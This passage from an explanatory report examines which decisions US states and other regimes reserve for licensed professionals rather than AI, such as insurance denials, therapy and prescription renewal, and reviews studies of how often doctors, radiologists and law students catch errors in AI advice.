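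| ABA model rules, for US lawyers | The supervising lawyer | Beforehand, through policies and training, then as the tool and task require | Not always, if earlier testing justifies reliance on the tool | No set record, but efforts must be reasonable |
| General Medical Council, for UK doctors delegating to colleagues | The doctor who delegates | When deciding to delegate | No | No set test of supervision; the doctor answers for the steps taken to keep the patient safe |
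| UK auditing standards | The engagement partner | Throughout the audit and before signing | The partner leads every audit but need not read every paper | Who reviewed what, when and how far |
| Responsible charge, for US engineers | The licensed engineer | From conception to completion | Yes, for everything they seal | A seal, backed by actual control of the work |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody by licence; the reviewer needs competence and authority | Before the decision, or on request where an exception applies | Yes, unless an exception applies | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
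| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Nobody by licence; the reviewer needs real authority | Before the decision, or afterwards if the person asks | No, if safeguards are in place; tighter limits apply to sensitive data | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (listed uses, from December 2027) | Nobody by licence; overseers need competence, training and authority | While the system is in use | No | Technical documents from the maker and logs from the user |

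## Which decisions must stay with a qualified professional?

Professionals can delegate most casework, but laws and professional rules reserve some decisions for qualified people. Traditionally these rules stopped unqualified people from making those decisions. Since 2024, American states have passed laws to stop software from making them too, mainly in health insurance, psychotherapy and medical care. The states differ considerably on which decisions they reserve.

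### Health-insurance denials

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. The insurer's reviewers decide whether the treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. The Mountain View Voice reported that UnitedHealthcare and other large insurers have faced class actions over their use of AI to deny claims.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. The clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A refusal sent to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the clinician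 responsible.

The Act allows ordinary staff to approve a request, and its ban on software denying, delaying or modifying care does not prevent software from approving one. Read alone, a later sentence would require a clinician to make every determination of medical necessity, but it refers back to the clause on denials, so it is more naturally read as applying only to them.

Other states have followed. Six had such laws by August 2025, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more, and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) adds Texas and Connecticut, bringing the total to 15. The table shows ten of them.

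| State | What the law requires of a person | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed clinician makes every denial, delay or modification | January 2025 |
| Nebraska | A clinician reviews each claim before the insurer rejects it | Passed June 2025 |
| Texas | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Passed 2025 |
| Washington | A licensed clinician makes every denial based on medical necessity | June 2026 |
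| Iowa | Software may do the first review, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes any denial or downgrade | July 2026 |
| Alabama | AI may not be the only decision-maker on coverage | October 2026 |
| Colorado | A qualified professional reviews any denial based on medical necessity | January 2027 |
| Georgia | A clinical peer takes part in the review before a denial goes out | January 2027 |
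| Utah | Whoever makes a denial uses independent medical judgement | January 2027 |
| Illinois | A person makes or reviews each decision to pay a claim at a lower billing code | January 2028 |

Small differences in a law's wording can change how much of a decision software may make. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* lets software "participate in decision-making processes" and requires only that a clinical peer participate too, although the software may not supersede the peer's judgement. An early draft before the Texas Legislature was much stricter and would have stopped insurers using software even to suggest a denial. The final text bars software only from making a denial, "wholly or partly", so it is unclear whether a doctor may accept one that the software recommends.

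Some states also require insurers to report how they use the software. Washington insurers must tell the state each year what percentage of their denials they made with the help of AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

### Why reserve only the refusal?

Most of these laws leave approvals to the machine, but the usual argument for them doesn't explain why. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's Act, said that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs". If that is true, it is also true when the algorithm approves an operation.

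A better explanation is that a clinician who knows the patient has already asked for the treatment, so using software to refuse it overrides that clinician's judgment, while using software to approve it does not. A wrong approval also mostly costs the insurer money, but a wrong refusal can leave the patient without an operation, and the insurer saves money by refusing. This reasoning predates AI. Since 2017, Arkansas has let a "qualified person" on an insurer's staff approve a request but has required a physician to refuse one.

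Leaving approvals to software has its own risks. The software may approve unnecessary surgery, which can injure the patient and which other policyholders help pay for. If it approves the easy requests, doctors also see only the ones it would not approve, and may start each file expecting to find a reason to refuse.

California has applied similar reasoning to employment. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

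### Therapy and prescribing

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may also book appointments, process bills and prepare therapy notes. The client must agree in writing before a therapist uses AI on a recorded session. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

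The Illinois Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone in distress, so the state reserves the conversation itself for qualified professionals, whatever the outcome. An insurer's doctor can check a proposed refusal before the insurer sends it, but in therapy much of the treatment is the talking, and a therapist who reads the transcript afterwards cannot change what the client heard.

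Nevada passed a similar law in 2025, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee's law is narrower than most, since it stops companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. Idaho has a comparable law, while Utah permits mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. A chatbot that is legal in Utah may count as an unlicensed therapist in Illinois (Quartz, 2026).

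California's therapy bill, SB 903, would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. The legislature passed it with only one vote against across the two final votes recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he thought the restrictions were too broad, partly because professionals would have had to approve routine screening results.

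California's AB 1979, signed by Governor Newsom, takes effect in January 2027. It bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law already reserves to licensed people. The Act does not list these functions, so its reach depends on older licensing laws. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, and prescribing requires an appropriate prior examination. The doctor can do this examination without seeing the patient in person or talking to them live, if that is consistent with the standard of care.

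The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements for a trial, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

### Serious harm and untestable answers

Arguments for reserving decisions for a qualified professional differ in which decisions they cover. Perhaps the most intuitive is that decisions where a mistake would be irreversible need the most careful decision-maker available. For example, an appeal may reverse an insurer's refusal to pay for a scan, but a tumour can grow in the meantime.

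However, the risk of serious harm is only a reason to give a decision to whoever makes the fewest mistakes, even if that is the software. Waiting for a professional can also do permanent harm. The argument for keeping high-stakes decisions with a professional is therefore strongest when the software's error rate is unknown and a short delay is safe. It applies to refusing someone major surgery or deporting them, but barely applies to a £500 debt.

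A law can sensibly reserve just one of the possible answers for a professional only if that answer is clearly more dangerous than the other. Insurance refusals usually meet this condition. In child protection, neither answer should be left to software, because leaving a child with a violent parent can be as disastrous as taking a child from a safe home.

A related argument is that decisions should stay with a professional when carrying them out destroys the evidence of whether they were right. Once a court removes a child, nobody can find out what would have happened at home. People trust software mainly because of its track record, which will always be incomplete for such decisions. A professional can at least give reasons, which a colleague or judge can question.

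But the professional's track record is just as incomplete, and people sometimes find their reasons after making up their minds. Software is easier to test in one respect, since a tester can run the same case twice and change only the family's postcode. So this argument supports requiring written reasons and a second opinion more strongly than it supports requiring a licence. It applies only to predictions that the decision makes untestable, which excludes those that can be checked later, such as whether a debtor will pay an instalment on time.

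### Judgement and examination

Some rules leave the decision-maker to choose between values. An official deciding whether deportation would interfere too much with family life has to weigh a child's interests against immigration control, and more data will not settle how much each should count. One view is that a person with authority should make such choices and answer for them. The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation follows this approach in its guidance to regulators, where it considers AI most suitable for lower-risk tasks, such as checking whether an application is complete, and not for judging whether a person is suitable to hold a licence.

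Professional training doesn't give anyone special authority over values. A surgeon knows how often hip replacements fail, but the patient should decide whether less pain is worth months of recovery. Other choices of this kind belong to courts or elected politicians. Professionals also disagree with each other, so when they have discretion, the result can depend on who is on duty. They have the strongest claim to judgements that depend on an expert standard, such as whether an error in a company's accounts is large enough to mislead investors.

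Another reason to involve a professional is that case files are incomplete. A nurse may notice that a patient who says she feels fine is breathless after crossing the room, and a social worker may notice which parent a child avoids. Software that works only from a form will not have this information.

This is a good reason for someone to meet the person, but the one who does so need not make the decision. The doctors who refuse operations under California's Act work from records and don't have to examine the patient. If nobody wrote down the patient's breathlessness, these doctors will miss it just as the software would. The argument applies to therapy, new diagnoses and child protection only if the professional meets the person or talks to someone who has.

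### Rights and the chance to be heard

When a government takes away someone's liberty, home or permission to trade, it normally acts through an official authorised by law. The New Zealand ministry requires authorised decision-makers, not automated systems, to make decisions that affect rights, obligations or public trust. People can then identify who used the power and challenge them.

However, a legislature can authorise a machine to make decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allowed a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an official was responsible for its operation. Delay can also deprive people of their rights, for instance when a claimant waits months for money they are legally owed. The officials who refuse benefits or licences rarely belong to a licensed profession. The argument applies to the use of public power, and perhaps to dismissal from a job, but it supports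 requiring an accountable official more than a doctor or lawyer.

People may also have a claim to be heard by someone who can make an exception to the rule. A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital wants to explain this to a person who can extend it. A call-centre worker who can only repeat the deadline cannot help her, and neither can a licensed doctor who must apply the insurer's criteria without exception.

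Hearing everyone before deciding would slow down the many people who have nothing to add. Exceptions also tend to favour people who argue well. Letting the machine decide and offering a hearing to anyone who asks would take less time, and UK data-protection law now often permits this. But people who are ill or frightened may be the least likely to ask. This concern applies mostly to refusals and penalties, because people who get what they wanted have little to complain about. The telephone number included in a Californian refusal helps, but it goes to the patient's doctor rather than the patient.

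### Prescription renewal in Utah

Doctors and officials in Utah disagree about whether renewing a prescription should be reserved for a qualified professional. On 6 January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, an AI company, renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. These include diabetes and high blood pressure, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026). Doctors' checks are due to ease in stages as the pilot goes on.

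In a letter on 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need changing, side effects or new drug interactions may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working. They also objected that the board had heard about the agreement only after it was made. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board.

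The American College of Physicians (2026), whose members are specialists in adult medicine, wrote to the board in June that before refilling a prescription, a doctor may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses and whether the patient is taking the drug as prescribed. The College added that a refill request can also be when someone notices that a condition is getting worse.

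The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board's letter the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials explained that the software must check for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and ask whether the drug is still working. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a doctor. Patients still need to see a physician regularly, by video if they prefer. Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was reviewing every renewal at that stage, and noted that the board's role is advisory.

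According to News From The States, Utah hopes the system will reduce clinicians' workload, avoid gaps in medication and give more patients access to care. Doctronic said it aimed to safely expand "routine care access", in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

Although they describe renewals differently, as "routine" or as a matter of "clinical judgement", both sides accept that someone or something must assess the patient first. They disagree about whether software can do it. The board overstates its case when it says that every refill needs a clinical decision. American doctors often authorise up to a year of refills at once, without reassessing the patient before each one. It makes more sense to require clinical judgement when that authorisation runs out.

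Software can ask about dizziness and check a list of interacting drugs as reliably as a busy doctor can. It is more likely to miss a problem when a patient gives a misleading answer, such as reporting no side effects because he has not connected his new cough with his blood-pressure pills. A doctor who knows him might make the connection. The case for requiring a doctor to renew prescriptions is therefore weaker if, in practice, doctors approve renewals from a queue of electronic requests without contacting the patient.

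The College itself acknowledges that interrupting treatment can cause serious harm, and a patient who waits two weeks for a doctor's approval may spend those weeks without the drug. Neither the state's reply nor the College's letter includes an estimate of how often this happens, so it is hard to know how much the pilot could help.

The College opposes renewals without a doctor's prior approval "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, with suitable physician oversight, so it would not reserve renewals for doctors forever. It also warns that agreement between the software and the reviewing doctors is not enough, because researchers need to look for important problems that the software misses. This position is more convincing than the board's, because if the objection to AI renewals is that they might harm patients, evidence about harm should be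 able to resolve it.

### The case against long lists

Professional groups have often asked for much broader protection. National Nurses United (2026) wanted California's AB 1979 to reserve for licensed professionals every activity that requires their judgement, including patient assessments, handovers between staff and clinical documentation. Farouk (2026) replied on behalf of the state's hospitals in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI helps clinicians detect cancer early and gives them more time. The Act as passed lets AI handle documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement. By then the California Hospital Association listed its position as neutral in its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

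Reserving a decision for professionals takes their time. Suppose a medical practice receives 1,200 renewal requests a month and a doctor spends five minutes on each. That takes 100 hours, or most of one doctor's working month. If the practice cannot spare those hours, patients will wait longer or the doctor will spend less time on each request.

It can also leave some people without help. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* reported that more people were trying AI for mental health while the country was short of therapists. The Illinois Act exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so it may remove products that do claim to offer it while leaving people free to confide in general chatbots. That would be a poor result if the banned products were safer.

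Critics also suspect professions of protecting their members' work. The California Medical Association sponsored the state's insurance law, according to the California State Senate website, and the California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. But hospitals, insurers and software companies had a financial interest in opposing AB 1979, and some professionals, including dentists, radiologists and physician groups, opposed at least its earlier versions. A sponsor's motives are a reason to ask for evidence that a task needs a licence, but they do not determine whether it does.

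The most damaging objection is that reserving a decision for a professional may add only a signature. In the renewal example, a doctor who spends 30 seconds on each request can clear the whole month's work in ten hours. That would satisfy the law, but the doctor would be unlikely to notice much. Laws that only forbid insurers to rely "solely" on AI are especially open to this problem. California and Washington at least specify what the reviewer must consider. California also requires insurers to review the software's accuracy periodically, but not to measure how many of its errors the reviewing doctors catch.

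A bill in Congress would go further by barring reviewers from presuming that an AI's output is valid (Skeete, 2026, *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*). Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the AI without being punished for it. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom vetoed another California bill, AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they override clinical software. Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards. California has required hospitals to preserve clinicians' independent judgement but has not added this protection for clinicians who exercise it.

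### Five decisions

Some decisions fall under several of these arguments and others under almost none.

| Decision | Serious or permanent harm | Value judgement | Need to meet the person | Hard to check later | Loss of rights | Claim to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a blood-pressure drug | Sometimes | Little | At intervals | Partly | No | Mainly if refused |
| Denying an operation | Often | Some | Usually already done by the treating doctor | Yes | Loss of cover | Strong |
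| Settling a debt claim | Rarely | Yes, the client's own | Rarely | Partly | Only by consent | The client decides |
| Removing a child from home | Yes, either way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Signing an audit opinion | Sometimes, for investors | Yes | Some, to question managers | Often | No | Little |

There is only a weak case for always requiring a professional to renew a stable patient's blood-pressure prescription. Readings and blood tests can reveal many problems, and missed doses are harmful too. A clinician should still reassess the patient at set intervals, make any change of treatment, and handle cases where the software refuses a renewal, since those patients may be left without medication. Whether a doctor must also approve each renewal in between should depend on how many serious problems the software misses.

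Only a clinician who knows the relevant field should deny an operation. A denial may cause the patient lasting harm, and nobody will see how the operation would have gone. The reviewer needs the full records and the power to make an exception to the insurer's criteria, so that the patient's doctor can argue the case to someone able to assess it and change the decision. Software can approve requests, subject to checks for unnecessary treatment.

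The decision to settle a debt claim belongs to the client. American conduct rules, for example, require lawyers to follow the client's decision on settlement. A plumber owed £2,000 may sensibly accept £1,500 this week, and needs no licence to make that choice. Software can explain the offer and estimate the chances of winning. A lawyer should step in if the debtor has brought a counterclaim, or if the client doesn't seem to understand what they would be giving up.

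All six arguments apply to removing a child from home. A social worker has to meet the family, and the parents need to be heard by someone with the power to leave the child at home. In England a court makes the care order, which is a stronger safeguard than a social worker's signature. Software may help to organise the evidence. A professional should also decide whether to close a case, because a child left in danger does not receive a formal refusal that could be appealed.

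A qualified auditor should sign the audit opinion, even if software does most of the testing. Software can test every transaction, but somebody must still judge whether the managers' explanations are believable and whether the remaining errors matter. The people who rely on the opinion may never meet the auditor, and a wrong opinion may go unnoticed for years if the company stays solvent. UK law requires a named individual to sign for the audit firm, and investors have some protection because that person could lose their licence.

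## How often do professionals catch the machine's mistakes?

Reserving a decision for a doctor or an auditor protects people only if the professional notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, often by giving doctors AI advice that contains deliberate errors. Doctors miss many of these errors, but the share they miss varies too much between tasks to give a single catch rate for the profession.

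### ChatGPT's advice with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so they were probably better prepared than most doctors.

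Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%.

The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group could easily have slightly stronger diagnosticians or more unfinished cases by chance. A statistical model estimates the effect of such imbalances and removes it from the gap. In effect, the model estimated that the physicians who got flawed advice would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice, so the raw gap understates the harm by that amount.

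Both scores cover sound cases as well as flawed ones, so neither is a catch rate. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses allow a rough estimate. They were right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the other. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it got about 62% of its three flawed cases right. But only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians in the second group never saw the bad advice. If they did as well as the group with sound advice, those who did consult ChatGPT got roughly half of the flawed cases right. This estimate rests on several assumptions, but it suggests a much lower catch rate than the average scores do.

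The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the gap may come from the loss of good advice on three cases.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply to the trial that bad advice from a colleague also misleads doctors. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the trial as a way to measure automation bias. But a gap in scores cannot show that physicians trusted ChatGPT more than they would have trusted a person. Showing that would require another group of physicians who received the same wrong advice under a consultant's name.

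In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction to help with a hypothetical decision and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the result was the same when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

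The objection is a good one, but it doesn't make the supervision any safer, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis whether the doctor deferred to software or to a colleague. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors tend to follow any confident adviser, they need to know which pieces of advice to doubt, and reminding them that this adviser is a machine won't help much.

### Warning cues

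Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warning cues make physicians less likely to defer to wrong advice. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained clinically significant errors in three cases for both groups, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, shown so that the physicians would know roughly what to expect. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

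Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be large or barely worth having. The trial tested the two cues only together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

The traffic light may work less well outside an experiment. When researchers insert an error into a recommendation, other models will often get the case right and give the altered advice a low rating. But if ChatGPT makes the mistake itself, perhaps because the symptoms suggest a more common disease, the other models may make it too. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, and might check it less carefully than if there had been no light.

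It may also matter when doctors see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is easy to try, but they then have to do the diagnostic work themselves, which is part of the work the software was supposed to save.

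### Experience and evidence in plain view

Experienced professionals catch more errors, but in the hardest test they still did not catch most of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI product suggested a rating for each. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

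| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups perform almost equally well when the suggestions are right. A hospital that checked only those cases would conclude that its newest radiologists could supervise the software. Every radiologist could also see the image, so access to the original evidence doesn't guarantee that people will use it to correct the machine.

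Results from elsewhere in medicine are less bleak. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, describes an older study of software that reads heart traces. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians rejected the diagnosis about three-quarters of the time. They accepted it in the other quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The mistakes were the software's own rather than planted ones.

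Doctors catch an even larger share of the mistakes in notes transcribed by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, removing about seven-eighths of them. Transcription errors are often easy to spot because a misheard drug name makes the sentence nonsensical.

A series of cases can be harder to judge than a single one. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues tested doctors with a fictitious disease. An AI wrongly sorted patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive.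 In the second, it didn't work for anyone, and the doctors still didn't notice. Lay people had made much the same mistakes in an earlier study. Because the disease was fictitious, doctors couldn't use their medical knowledge, so the experiments tested how they learn from results more than their expertise. But a supervisor who hopes to detect a faulty system by watching how its cases turn out also has to learn from results.

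### Google's g-AMIE study

In most of these experiments, a doctor solves a problem with a machine's advice. Google's study of g-AMIE, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), is closer to supervising a whole case. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then drafts a medical note, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician later reads these with the full transcript, can edit any part, and either authorises sending the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision.

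The researchers tested it on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Each actor also went through the same case with clinicians from two comparison groups, one of 20 early-career primary care physicians and the other of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. These clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same documents. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had taken the history. A separate panel of physicians rated the work before and after the edits.

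Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Reviews took slightly longer for g-AMIE's cases than for the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, add that the reviewers found the work mentally demanding.

Before review, g-AMIE's drafts put the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases on automated grading, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. By the panel's ratings, converted into numbers of cases, the reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of four of the 60 g-AMIE drafts, worsened 13 and left 43 about the same. The same reviewers improved 12 of the early-career physicians' drafts and ten of those from the nurse practitioners and physician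 assistants.

Editing did tend to improve the follow-up arrangements in g-AMIE's plans, although it tended to make the recommendations for tests worse. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, according to the researchers' own reading of the edits. These made-up details were about as common as misremembered facts in the clinicians' notes.

Several things may explain why the edits didn't help more. A good draft has more room to get worse than better. The reviewers had no training in this way of working, and some of them edited with billing or other doctors in mind, while the panel was judging the quality of care. Doctors also disagree with each other, so one may regard a change as an important correction and another may regard it as a mistake. The study doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong in all 13 cases, but it does undermine the assumption that a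 physician's edits are corrections. In 43.3% of g-AMIE cases, the panel thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately.

Google paid for the study and its staff ran most of it. Actors with scripted illnesses are also easier to interview than real patients, and nobody could examine the actors. Google has since begun clinical studies with real patients, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

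The way a professional edits a draft can create mistakes. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts by hand, and corrected others by telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing by hand but introduced errors. A doctor who asks the AI to fix one sentence has to reread the whole answer, because the AI may have changed other sentences too.

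### Court staff and lawyers

Legal work has been studied much less, and most of the participants have been students. In one of the few tests with practising lawyers, four software licensing specialists saved substantial time with an AI tool, but the researchers did not measure whether their accuracy changed.

The most informative legal experiment concerns default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first examined how well these checks work without AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, but the court had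 granted all six. These were creditors' mistakes rather than a machine's, but they show how little even qualified staff may catch in four minutes.

The researchers then built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links to the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 real cases, with or without the assistant. The researchers planted no errors, so the students faced the assistant's own mistakes. Its error rate on individual requirements ranged from 2% to 13%.

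Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly than unaided students and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but some accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right, a risk with every kind of mistake. The help from correct recommendations outweighed this harm.

The assistant helped much more with some defects than with others. In 18 cases, the creditor had asked for more in the request for judgment than in the original complaint. Unaided students caught 61% of these and assisted students caught 94%. In six cases, the documents did not properly show how the debt had passed from one owner to the next, and both groups missed half of these. Six cases are too few to prove much, but tracing ownership takes more reasoning than comparing two figures, and a link to the right page doesn't replace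 that reasoning.

The students had advantages that court staff lack, including a ten-minute limit and a checklist of the requirements. But staff attorneys have often handled hundreds of these cases and know what judges want. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

Invented citations get past review in real legal work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained them, and the number was growing each year. Many people therefore fail to do even the simplest check. The figure doesn't give a catch rate, because some of the filings came from people representing themselves and nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing.

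Software can do some of this checking, but its false alarms create extra work. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4%, the best result they highlight, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false. After several false warnings in a row, a lawyer may not check the next one.

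### The errors that reviewers miss most

Reviewers have the most trouble catching omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) divides errors in legal drafts into errors of commission, such as a misquoted judgment, and errors of omission, such as a missing leading case. A lawyer can check a quotation against its source, but nothing in the draft points to the missing case. *For the record* makes the same point about medical notes.

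One of the g-AMIE cases shows how a symptom can be missing from the note a physician reviews. The actor played a 47-year-old woman with a probable stomach ulcer. The system asked about her pain, diet, medicines and family history, then summarised her answers and asked if it had missed anything. She mentioned only then that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. If she hadn't, the reviewing physician would have received a tidy note without the most worrying symptom. Across all the cases, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed, more than either human group did.

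The physician who reviewed that case also didn't add a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium behind many ulcers, though the plan didn't specify one. The plans that began with the human clinicians did include the test.

Reviewers can find some omissions by reading the output, so *From Process to Evidence* goes too far in concluding that this is impossible even in principle and that the only way to find omissions is to do the work again. A doctor who knows what an ulcer plan normally contains can notice that a test is missing, and a checklist makes this easier. But reading the draft won't reveal a fact specific to the patient that the system never asked about or recorded, just as reading a summary won't show a conveyancer that a covenant has been left out.

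Errors that match what the reviewer already believes are probably hard to catch too. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles but badly on recent changes to statutes, where up to 31.7% of answers were confidently wrong. An answer based on the old law will look right to a lawyer who learned that rule and missed the amendment. The same researchers surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. Checking that a case exists, though, won't reveal that Parliament has since changed the law.

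### What planted errors cannot show

Researchers plant many errors because studying rare ones takes much longer. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, 22 physicians had three flawed cases each. If only 2% of the recommendations had been wrong, each physician would have needed 150 cases to see three flawed ones. At the trial's pace of 12.5 minutes a case, that would have taken each physician about 31 hours instead of 75 minutes.

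Catch rates could be lower in daily work than in the trials. A physician who finds one bad recommendation in a set of six has good reason to distrust the others. A physician who has approved 200 sound drafts since Monday lacks that reason, and may also have far less time for each draft.

Other differences suggest that professionals may catch more mistakes at work than in experiments. At work they can telephone the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a real person will suffer if they get it wrong. Researchers also choose which errors to plant, so participants will miss more than they would of the machine's ordinary mistakes if the planted errors are especially convincing, and fewer if they are glaring.

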